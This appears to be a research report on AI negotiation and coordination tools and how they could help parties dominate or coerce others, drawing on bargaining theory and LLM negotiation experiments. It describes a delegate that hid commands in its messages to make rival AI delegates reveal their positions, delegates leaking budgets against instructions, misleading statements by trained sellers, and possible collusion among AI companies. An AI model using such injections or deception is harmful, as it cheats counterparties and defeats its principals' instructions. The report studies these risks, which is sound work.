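# AI coordination tools as instruments of domination

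## What are AI coordination tools, and how can cooperation harm people outside it?

AI coordination tools are AI systems that help people, companies or states find, negotiate, monitor or enforce agreements. A few exist as early products, but most are still proposals. Supporters hope the tools will help rivals who now fail to agree because talks are slow or neither side can check on the other. Such rivals include AI companies racing to build more powerful systems and states that would disarm if they could trust their neighbours to do the same. But a system that works out what the other side would accept, or detects a broken promise within hours, is as useful to a price-fixing ring as to the parties to a climate treaty.

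Two roles recur in the proposals. An AI delegate negotiates or acts for one party, its principal, much as a lawyer acts for a client. An AI mediator stands between the parties and proposes terms or joint statements. Outsiders are people who are affected by an agreement but have no part in it. They have no delegate in the talks, and no mediator asks them what they want.

### Six kinds of tool

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might manage the arrival of advanced AI, describes six such tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The piece belongs to a series that Forethought introduced in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The series overview sorts the tools into three that help people reach agreements and three that give them reason to trust one another or an institution.

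The first tool is facilitation, in which an AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, summarises where they agree and differ, and suggests a next step. People approve or complain, and the system revises. Eighty households in one building could settle how to pay for a new roof without meeting. The second is automated negotiation, in which each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates bargain through a neutral mediator that receives confidential information from every side. A retailer and a supplier might trade price against delivery dates and minimum orders, across far more combinations than two human negotiators would try. The third is matchmaking, which Forethought calls background networking. An AI helper draws up a private profile of what a person wants and can offer, then searches a registry of others' profiles. Two small exporters who each fill half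 a shipping container could find each other this way.

The first tool in the other group is arbitration. The parties name an AI adjudicator in their contract, and if they have a dispute, it gathers the records, hears both sides and explains its decision. It may also release money that a third party is holding until the dispute ends. For example, a web designer and a client who disagree about whether a site was finished can get a cheap decision, with a right of appeal.

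Structured transparency reveals the answer to an agreed question while hiding the underlying data. For democratic oversight, an AI system inside a sealed store of an institution's records would compare the institution's public claims with its files. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software, and such a check might have exposed the gap between its public confidence in the software and its internal fault reports. Confidential monitoring works similarly between two willing parties, who jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reads everything, reports only the answers and deletes the data. A clothing brand could learn that a factory buys no cotton from banned sources without learning who the factory's suppliers are.

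These are design sketches, and they provide no evidence about what the tools would do once thousands of people used them. Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, that nobody can build an adjudicator whose neutrality the parties can fully verify, and that the problem of making a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of flattering the principal remains unsolved. Theorems about bargaining with private information also imply that a party will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly fair mediator.

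It also discusses how these tools could be misused. Confidential tools in particular could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. AI companies might collude against everyone else. A coup is a coordination problem, since each plotter fears that the others will back out or inform. A tool that let plotters secretly confirm each other's commitment would remove much of that fear. Matchmaking also poses a dilemma, because companies and states can use widely visible profiles for surveillance, while wholly private profiles let criminals find partners unobserved.

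An earlier essay, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), conceded that some of these tools could help "small cliques" gain and keep power at the expense of the rest of society. It singled out commitment tools, which make it hard for a party to go back on its word. They strengthen threats as well as promises, so actors might race to extort one another. Forethought still expects that speeding up carefully chosen versions would do more good than harm, but says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions those are.

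### Why a step towards cooperation can do harm

In this report, partial coordination means the familiar, everyday kind of cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it, as when bidders at an auction agree to keep the price down or students share answers in an exam.

 

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out a research programme for the field, describes harmful cooperation by criminals who build trust through reputation systems on the darkweb, and by interest groups that work together to move wealth to themselves without producing any. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, and notes that existing law may not cover some forms of it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of what sustains cooperation among language-model agents, warns that agents who cooperate while disregarding others can lower collective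 welfare.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2020 essay that full cooperation among everybody is better than none, but that the result can be worse than no cooperation if some people learn to act together before the rest do. He had a practical reason to care, because a blockchain's security depends on its operators not banding together. A majority acting together can rewrite recent entries in the shared record.

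Suppose three villages draw water from one river. The two upstream could dig a canal together, which would raise their harvests but leave the riverbed dry further down. Alternatively, all three could build a reservoir together.

| | Upper village | Middle village | Lower village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Upper and middle villages agree on a canal | 27 | 27 | 0 | 54 |
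| All three agree on a reservoir | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The reservoir is the best option. The canal is a real gain in cooperation for the two villages that dig it, but it leaves the valley as a whole poorer than it was when nobody cooperated.

Buterin also draws on the majority game, a standard model in the theory of coalitions. Three players, A, B and C, share a prize of 100, and any two of them can seize the whole prize and divide it as they like. If they start with a third each, A and B can do better by taking 50 each and leaving C with nothing. C then offers A a new pact, 60 for A and 40 for C, and A accepts. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C 60 and keeps 40. The bargaining never settles, because any pair that holds less than 100 between them can gain by breaking away. A stable division would therefore have to give every pair at least 100. Adding up the holdings of the three pairs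 counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 150 in total, but the prize is only 100. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving the core, and in this game the core is empty.

This churning gives the loser some protection, though it looks like a defect, because whoever has nothing today can tempt one of the winners away tomorrow. Suppose A and B obtain a tool that makes their first pact binding. They keep 50 each, C gets nothing, and C's counter-offer comes too late to change the split. If all three had used the tool at the start to bind themselves to equal shares, it would have protected C.

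In the majority game, the prize is fixed and no law restrains the players, whereas most real cooperation also produces something. Because of that difference, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes as a working hypothesis that large and broadly distributed gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off on balance. Cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that the benefits should often outweigh. Gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train. Life and society also seem to have moved towards larger and more inclusive groups, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

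The historical argument is the weakest of these. The same paper observes that competition between groups plausibly drove those transitions, and a record of the groups that grew contains little about what happened to the ones they absorbed or destroyed. The other two arguments depend on the skill of cooperating being "broadly distributed". In the river valley, only two of the three villages gained that skill, and the hypothesis doesn't cover that case. The paper treats the balance between benefit and exclusion as an open question.

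### Splitting 100

Two terms from bargaining theory help to show who gains from a deal. A party's disagreement point is what it gets without a deal, and the surplus is how much more the parties get in total with one. For example, two firms might earn 100 a year together, while alone the first would earn 40 and the second 10. Their disagreement points are then 40 and 10, and the surplus is 100 − (40 + 10) = 50. If they share the surplus equally, each gets 25 more than its disagreement point, so the first ends up with 65 and the second with 35.

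The firms don't have to share the surplus equally. The second firm gains from any deal that pays it more than 10, and the first from any that pays it more than 40, so the second firm's income could be anywhere between 10 and 60. The disagreement points can also change. If the first firm cuts the second's solo earnings from 10 to nothing, the surplus rises to 60, and splitting it equally gives the first firm 70 and the second 30, although together they still produce 100. A larger surplus may therefore mean only that one side would earn less without a deal.

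By the same arithmetic, if the three villages negotiate over the reservoir before anyone digs a canal, their disagreement points are 20 each, the surplus is 30, and equal sharing gives everyone 30. If the upper two dig their canal first, the disagreement points become 27, 27 and 0. The surplus is then 36, each village receives 12 of it, and the final incomes are 39, 39 and 12. The lower village signs because 12 is better than nothing, but it had 20 before anyone cooperated. It is worse off even though all three villages now cooperate and the valley's total income has reached its maximum. Full cooperation therefore need not undo the harm done by earlier partial coordination.

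### Domination and hegemony

Economists would call the reservoir deal efficient because no other arrangement could make one village better off without making another worse off. It is also voluntary in the ordinary sense that the lower village could have refused. Neither word describes how much power the deal gives one party over another.

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) call that power domination. It is the power to interfere in another's choices at will, without having to answer to them. Pettit (1997) gave the first full-length modern statement of the view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its central value as political liberty, understood as independence from arbitrary power. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Republicanism* (2003), starts from the feeling of having one's welfare depend on someone else's decision, with no legal,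 physical or social means of answering back. The stock example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time.

Whether an agreement shares its benefits fairly is a separate question from whether it lets one party dominate another. Suppose the reservoir agreement lets the upper villages open and close the sluice gate as they see fit. In good years the lower village receives its full share of water, but it will hesitate to quarrel with the upper villages about anything else because they could cut off its supply. Raising the lower village's income from 12 to 30 would make the deal fairer, but the upper villages would still control the gate. A fixed schedule of flows, with a court that could overrule the upper villages, would remove the domination even if the lower village's income stayed at 12.

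Some critics of the republican view reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power nobody will ever use reduces it only slightly. This objection has some merit, and an easy way out of the agreement would also weaken the upper villages' power. But the likelihood of interference is hard to judge over a long agreement, and the people who control the gate in twenty years may not be the ones who signed.

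Hegemony is a lasting order whose rules one actor or bloc sets and enforces for others. The upper villages would have hegemony if they went on to set the terms for every later well, mill and bridge in the valley and punished anyone who broke them. Hegemony usually involves domination, though a leading power can reduce that domination by accepting courts or votes that bind it too.

AI coordination tools could lead to domination or hegemony in four ways. In bargaining, a party with a better AI delegate may take more of the surplus, or make the other side's outcome without a deal so bad that refusing is no longer a serious option. Through enforcement, a cartel or bloc can hold its members to a pact that harms outsiders. Monitoring can expand from verification, which checks that a party keeps an agreement, into surveillance, which watches the party beyond what it agreed to or for purposes it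 did not accept. In mediation, whoever controls the AI mediator can steer the parties towards terms the controller prefers while they believe they found those terms themselves.

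## Does the side with the better AI get the better deal?

Suppose a woman is selling a piano that she would otherwise give away, so any price is pure gain to her. The most her only potential buyer would pay is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and only he knows it. If she asks a price p, he buys whenever his figure is higher, which happens with probability (100 − p)/100, so she expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. Her best price is 50, at which she sells half the time and expects 25. When he buys, the piano is worth 75 to him on average, so he gains 25, and because this happens half the time he expects to gain 12.5. If the piano always sold, their combined gain would average 50, so the remaining 12.5 is lost because some sales don't happen. For example, a buyer who values the piano at 40 doesn't buy it, although both of them would have gained from a sale at 20.

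Now suppose the seller has an AI system that can work out from the buyer's messages and past purchases the most he would pay. She asks for that amount or a penny less, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. Every sale now goes through, so the total expected gain rises from 37.5 to 50, but she gets all of it and the buyer loses what he used to gain from the trade.

Some steps on the way there help the buyer too. If the system could tell only whether his figure was above or below 50, her best prices would be 50 for the high group and 25 for the low group, and both sides would do better than before.

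| What the seller knows | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range, 0 to 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Whether the buyer's figure is above or below 50 | 31.25 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| The buyer's exact figure | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the seller knows roughly what buyers would pay, she can sell to people she would otherwise have priced out, but if she knows exactly, she can take all they gain. The example also assumes that she can name a price and stick to it. If the buyer knew that she would otherwise give the piano away, and his delegate could hold firm at 5, nearly all of the gain would go to him. Who profits from better AI therefore depends on whether AI delegates can find the other side's limit and then stick to a demand. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments that bear on both abilities.

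### Project Deal

Most of these experiments use imaginary goods, but *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) used real ones. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office to trade their own belongings through AI delegates. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the delegate's instructions, and each delegate had $100 to spend. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat platform without consulting the employees again.

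Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them.

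In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals (2.07) with Opus than with Haiku. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a person roughly 12 or 13%, whether buying or selling. Some gaps were far larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38, with the same owner and buyer.

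Random assignment makes the difference in the number of deals fairly trustworthy. The price effects are less certain because they are measured only on completed sales. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, that skill would look like better haggling, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could inflate the effect.

Participants then rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku delegates 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker delegates did not notice their disadvantage. The press repeated this conclusion. The Decoder, for example, wrote in the headline of *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* that the losers don't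 even notice.

The survey is weak evidence for that headline. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the ranking is consistent with nobody noticing and with quite a few people noticing. The fairness averages could also hide complaints, because complaints in opposite directions cancel out on such a scale. It is still reasonable to expect losses to go unnoticed, because someone who gets $38 for a bike in an ordinary market never finds out that another delegate would have got $65.

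The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small things with colleagues, and some of them had asked their delegates to be nice. The company also made both models, ran the experiment and wrote it up. The result is good evidence that a gap can arise between two models of very different size, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between rival firms with lawyers, or between models from different developers.

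### How large is the advantage, and where does it come from?

Simulations with other models mostly find a gap too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes, with each model playing buyer and seller against every other. The selling model knew the wholesale cost, and the buying model had a budget. Three weaker models that sold to DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test, received between 7 and 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 got when it sold to a copy of itself. When the weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid only 1 to 2% more. These are percentages of the price, and the seller's percentage loss of profit would be larger because the wholesale cost has to be recovered first.

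The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in this test. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by 2.6 when the seller was GPT-3.5. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that all 13 of its models did better as sellers than as buyers, although they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. Project Deal found nearly equal effects on the two sides, so the pattern may depend on how the bargaining is set up.

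Some of the losses that Zhu and colleagues recorded resemble the piano example. Sellers asked early on how much buyers could spend, and many buyer delegates answered, although their instructions were to keep the budget private unless disclosure was necessary. The sellers then set their offers to match the budget, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. A seller has little need for an AI system that can infer a buyer's limit if the buyer's delegate will disclose it.

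Much of a price only covers costs, so a percentage of the price can hide how lopsided a deal is. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, instead measured shares of the surplus in 15,000 negotiations among five models over items from Craigslist and Amazon. The buyer's share ranged from 61.8%, when OpenAI's o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, down to 11.6%, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price and then came down over several rounds, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination by haggling, in which a buyer who gives in early pays more than one who resists, so the seller finds out how much each will pay without being told.

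In a third of the scenarios, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these scenarios, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell below its own minimum price 11.5% of the time. A weak AI negotiator can therefore leave the party it represents worse off than if it had never negotiated, which is a different kind of harm from getting a small share of the gains.

A more capable model is not always the better bargainer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did better. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller against the top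 models of the other two.

Patience mattered more than either. Each delegate's instructions stated how much value a deal lost with every round of delay. If a deal next round is worth 90% of a deal now, a delegate can afford to wait. At 40%, it should take 41 now over 100 next round. In the OpenAI pairings, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. A principal can write any figure into the instructions, regardless of how much it would really lose by waiting, so a change of wording can be worth more than a better model. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in shares to patience, but the factors they tested explain only about 15% of the total variation.

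*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which all the AI delegates ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and only their instructions differed. A team based largely at MIT invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the instructions, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the delegates. Friendly delegates reached more deals, while dominant ones took more from each deal. The delegate that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing delegates reveal their positions. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The delegate with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation and guarded its own plans. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, but they correlated moderately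 with people's ratings. They suggest that a delegate can take a large share without leaving the other side unhappy.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. The likely explanation is that the competitors made larger changes. They tested and rewrote whole strategies, while an employee who told an interviewer to "negotiate hard" changed the tone.

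Speed may matter as well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which delegates searched for restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers. The models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a quick reply an advantage 10 to 30 times that of a better offer. A marketplace owner whose rules decide who may reply first would therefore have real power. Newer or larger models did not always get better results here either. In the restaurant market, customers gained more with the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20b than with GPT-4o. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 44% with GPT-5, which ran on its minimal reasoning setting.

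### Knowing the limit and failing to use it

In the piano example, knowing the buyer's exact figure doubled the seller's income. But in experiments where AI delegates had this kind of knowledge, it often made their results worse.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of AI delegates bargained over rice, soap and similar goods for up to six rounds. In some trials, only the seller's delegate knew both sides' limits. It took 28% of the surplus with Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides and 41% with GPT-5.5, although theory predicts that it should take most of it. When only the buyer's delegate knew both limits, the seller got the larger share. The uninformed side came out ahead with all five models. Its delegate would open with an ambitious offer, and the informed delegate would gradually move towards that offer, even while making misleading statements about its own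 limit.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examined where the advantage is lost. AI delegates negotiated ten terms of a car sale, from price to warranty. Some sellers received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, and their written reasoning identified those priorities correctly and early. But they then gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return, so the buyers gained and the sellers lost. Final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. *LLM Rationalis?* (December 2025) reports a related failure over disagreement points, in which models conceded more when they had a good alternative and plenty of time, and less when they were in a weak position.

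The arithmetic of the piano example still holds despite these results, which show that general-purpose models, trained to be agreeable, are bad at using an advantage when they bargain. That protects the other side only until somebody trains a model to use its advantage, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues found easy to do. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise profit as a seller that knows the buyer's limit, and the average price moved in its favour by between 35 and 47% of the surplus. In one version the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on the trade, and an AI judge rated the trained seller as markedly less honest. The newest general-purpose models tested were Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and developers have since released stronger ones. The failure to exploit information was found in particular models in the spring of 2026, and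 it would be unwise to rely on it lasting.

### When both sides have strong models

Giving everybody a good delegate would remove the worst outcomes. In the supply-contract experiment, the cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the top models in none. In the consumer experiment, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a 17% discount from a GPT-3.5 seller but only 6% from a copy of itself.

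Equally capable models don't always get equal shares. When DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself, Bergemann and colleagues found an almost even split, but when o3 negotiated with itself, the seller took 67.7%. The seller went first in that test by posting a price, and o3's tendency to open very high turned a small first-mover advantage into a large one. Shares were also uneven between top models from different companies. Qwen3-Max gave up 79% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini gave up 61% when selling to Qwen3-Max. Better AI delegates on both sides would protect people from blunders and narrow the gap that comes from having a worse model, but they could also widen the gap between whoever sets the opening terms and whoever has to respond. In consumer markets, companies usually set those terms and customers respond.

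### From folding bikes to treaties

These results apply most directly to large firms that deal with many small counterparties. Walmart already uses AI from the company Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. A gain of a few per cent on each contract adds up for the buyer, while each supplier sees only its own terms and may find the loss too small to dispute.

Negotiations between states are much less like these experiments. In almost all of the experiments, a delegate received its principal's limit or goals ready-made, argued mainly about price, and never met the other side again. A government deciding how many inspectors to admit to its missile sites has no ready-made limit. Its ministries disagree about the limit, which moves during the talks, and officials would go over any text before a minister signed it. States also deal with each other for decades, so a delegation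 that drives a hard bargain today may suffer for it in the next round. We can't infer from Project Deal's percentages who would win an arms control negotiation.

Knowing the other side's limit does help in real diplomacy, and did long before AI. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for a battleship fleet seven tenths the size of America's. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned that Japan would settle for six tenths if pressed. The Americans held to six tenths, and Japan accepted. An AI system that could infer such limits from speeches, budgets and past concessions would give its owner some of the same advantage. None of the experiments above tested whether a model can do that with a real government.

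Project Deal also left out threats, which matter a great deal between states. Anyone who refused an offer still had the bike, the snowboard or the money, and no delegate could change that. A state can threaten to punish a refusal, and a better delegate might help it work out how much pressure the other side would bear.

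## When does better bargaining become coercion?

Suppose two firms, A and B, can earn 100 a year together, or 20 each on their own. The surplus is 60, and if they share it equally, each gets 50. A wants 70 and could get it in three ways.

A could bring new technology to the deal. If this raises what the firms earn together from 100 to 140, the surplus grows to 100 and each firm gets 70. A could instead find another partner with whom it would earn 60. That raises its disagreement point to 60 and cuts the surplus to 20, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. Or A could commit itself to starting a price war if B rejects its terms. Suppose the war would leave A with 15 and B with −25. The surplus is then 100 − (15 − 25) = 110, and each firm gets 55 more than its disagreement point, so A again gets 70 and B gets 30.

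| | A without a deal | B without a deal | To divide | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A brings new technology | 20 | 20 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| A finds another partner | 60 | 20 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| A threatens a price war | 15 | −25 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

B gets 30 in both of the last two rows, so its share alone can't show whether A coerced it. If B refuses when A has another partner, it still gets 20, but if it refuses when A threatens a price war, it ends up 45 worse off than if it had never met A. A reasonable test for coercion is whether one side has made refusal worse for the other than being left alone. The test is harder to apply when A threatens to stop providing something B has come to rely on, because people will disagree about whether being left alone includes still receiving it.

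The price war fits a model by the mathematician John Nash. His original theory of bargaining took the disagreement points as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to situations where the parties can threaten each other. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and then both state their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than 100, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

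If a and b are the disagreement points of A and B, A's share is (100 + a − b)/2. Only the difference between a and b matters, so a threat benefits the party making it if carrying it out would hurt the target more. The price war would cost A 5 and B 45. That raises a − b by 40 and moves 20 from B to A. B accepts, so the price war never happens and an outsider sees only a signed contract.

B may also be able to threaten A. If carrying out B's threat would cost B 5 and A 45, both disagreement points fall to −30 and the split returns to 50 each. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argued that in cases like this, gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out. They do cancel out in the split, but a breakdown in the talks now costs the firms a combined 160, up from 60.

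### What AI could add to a threat

In Nash's model, the best threat maximizes the difference between the harm to the target and the harm to the party making it. To find it, that party needs to know which supplier the target can't replace, which loan is about to fall due or which licence is up for renewal. An AI system could search far more records for such weak points than a human staff could. The evidence on whether it would use them well is indirect. A list of someone's priorities also shows what they would hate to lose, and the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study made poor use of such a list.

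The party making the threat also has to predict whether the target will yield. A gets 70 if B yields and 15 if B refuses, so if B refuses with probability q, A expects 70 − 55q. This exceeds the 50 A could have had without a threat only if q is below about 36%. An AI system that predicts refusals well would let A choose partners who will yield and keep its demands below the level they would reject.

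B may suspect that A is bluffing, because if B refuses, a price war would leave A with 15, while dropping the threat would leave it with 20. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make their threats believable by giving up their freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. A could do the same with software that starts the price war automatically when a deadline passes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement by themselves, and tamper-resistant hardware let people delegate elaborate conditional commitments to machines without a central authority. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible precisely because humans have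 less control over them. The software only makes A's threat believable if B can check that it exists and that A can't switch it off, since A could otherwise fake it.

Parties that deal with each other for years have less need to automate their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extended Nash's model to repeated games with contracts and found that enforcing threats was much less of a problem there than in the original. The price war suggests one reason. Fighting it costs A 5, but A gains an extra 20 from each later partner who gives in because of it. Automatic execution should therefore matter most between parties who meet only once.

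AI could also lower the cost of threatening many people at once. Around 2009 and 2010, the British law firm ACS:Law sent letters to thousands of internet users, accusing them of illegal file-sharing and typically demanding about £500, less than it would have cost to fight the case. When some of the claims reached court, the firm's client tried to drop them. A firm with AI delegates could tailor each letter to what the recipient fears and can afford, and would have the money to pursue people who refuse.

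### Extortion without an explicit threat

A party can also extort another without stating a threat, by how it responds to what the other does. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

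*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that one player can force a fixed, unfair relation between the two scores, whatever the other does. One such strategy never cooperates after the other player has defected. After the other player has cooperated, it cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it didn't. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds and averages 3.73 points a round, while the victim averages 1.91. Each would get 1 if both always defected, so the extortioner gains 2.73 above that level and the victim 0.91, a ratio of three to one. The victim can't do better by resisting, because any change that lowers the extortioner's score also lowers the victim's. A player who adjusts its moves only to raise its own score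 will therefore learn to give in.

People often resist extortion even when resisting costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds for money against computer programs, without being told what they were playing against. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents. But the students cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones as a result. When a student cooperated 10% less against the toughest extortionate program, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents.

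This protection may be weaker against machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying whether they knew they were playing a computer and whether they played 60 or 500 rounds. When students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Extortion did not outscore generosity in the other three conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to learn that giving in raises their own score. If that carries over to AI delegates, a delegate known to be software could make demands that people would punish in a human negotiator. But the students played for small sums against a program that never changed, and a company facing a rival's AI would be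 in a very different situation.

Extortion also works better when one side can easily replace the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player in each group swap a partner for someone waiting outside. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 players in the same position without it. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1. A slight majority of the powerful players held back, and everyone in their groups averaged 22.1 cents. A company that used AI delegates to deal with thousands of suppliers would have a similar power to replace them, and it might be less reluctant to extort them than the biology students in the experiment were.

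In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise cooperation breaks down. Rivalry can still sustain extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners earned less than generous players until the experimenters paid a bonus for beating one's partner, and then the extortioners refused to change. States and companies that care about staying ahead of each other already have a similar incentive.

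### Why the two kinds of skill overlap

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that progress in cooperative abilities may, as a by-product, improve coercive ones such as deception. A mediator needs to know what each side values to find a good deal, and an extortioner needs the same knowledge to find a good threat. Promises and threats both work only if the other side believes they will be carried out.

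In some cases, better bargaining makes coercion more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A tool that makes promises more credible also makes this crime more profitable, because the criminals can assure victims that they will restore the files. The paper also predicts that coercion with AI-controlled weapons will become more frequent if actors can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands. A machine could check whether every part of a twelve-part ultimatum had been met and respond at once, whereas a human commander might hesitate to act.

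A commitment can also harm the party that makes it. The restaurant chain Red Lobster promised unlimited shrimp for a fixed price, and some people blame the offer for its bankruptcy. If an AI delegate makes a fixed promise to cooperate, anyone able to adapt to that promise could exploit the delegate in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks* adds that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens the party that has it, but that doesn't help the other party in the negotiation.

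Denying coordination tools any power to threaten would be a mistake because successful cooperation, as *Open Problems* also points out, often depends on coercion, for example when a group punishes members who cheat. A climate treaty with no penalty for breaking it relies on goodwill. A better place to draw the line is between a penalty for breaking a rule the parties have accepted and a penalty for refusing a new demand. The first can make everyone's promises more reliable, while the second moves money from B to A. The distinction is less clear when a party accepted the rule under threat.

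### Simulated crises between language models

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how AI models handle threats in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose what it actually did. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and small random accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more extreme than the model intended.

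Threats mostly failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and posturing as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9% of the time.

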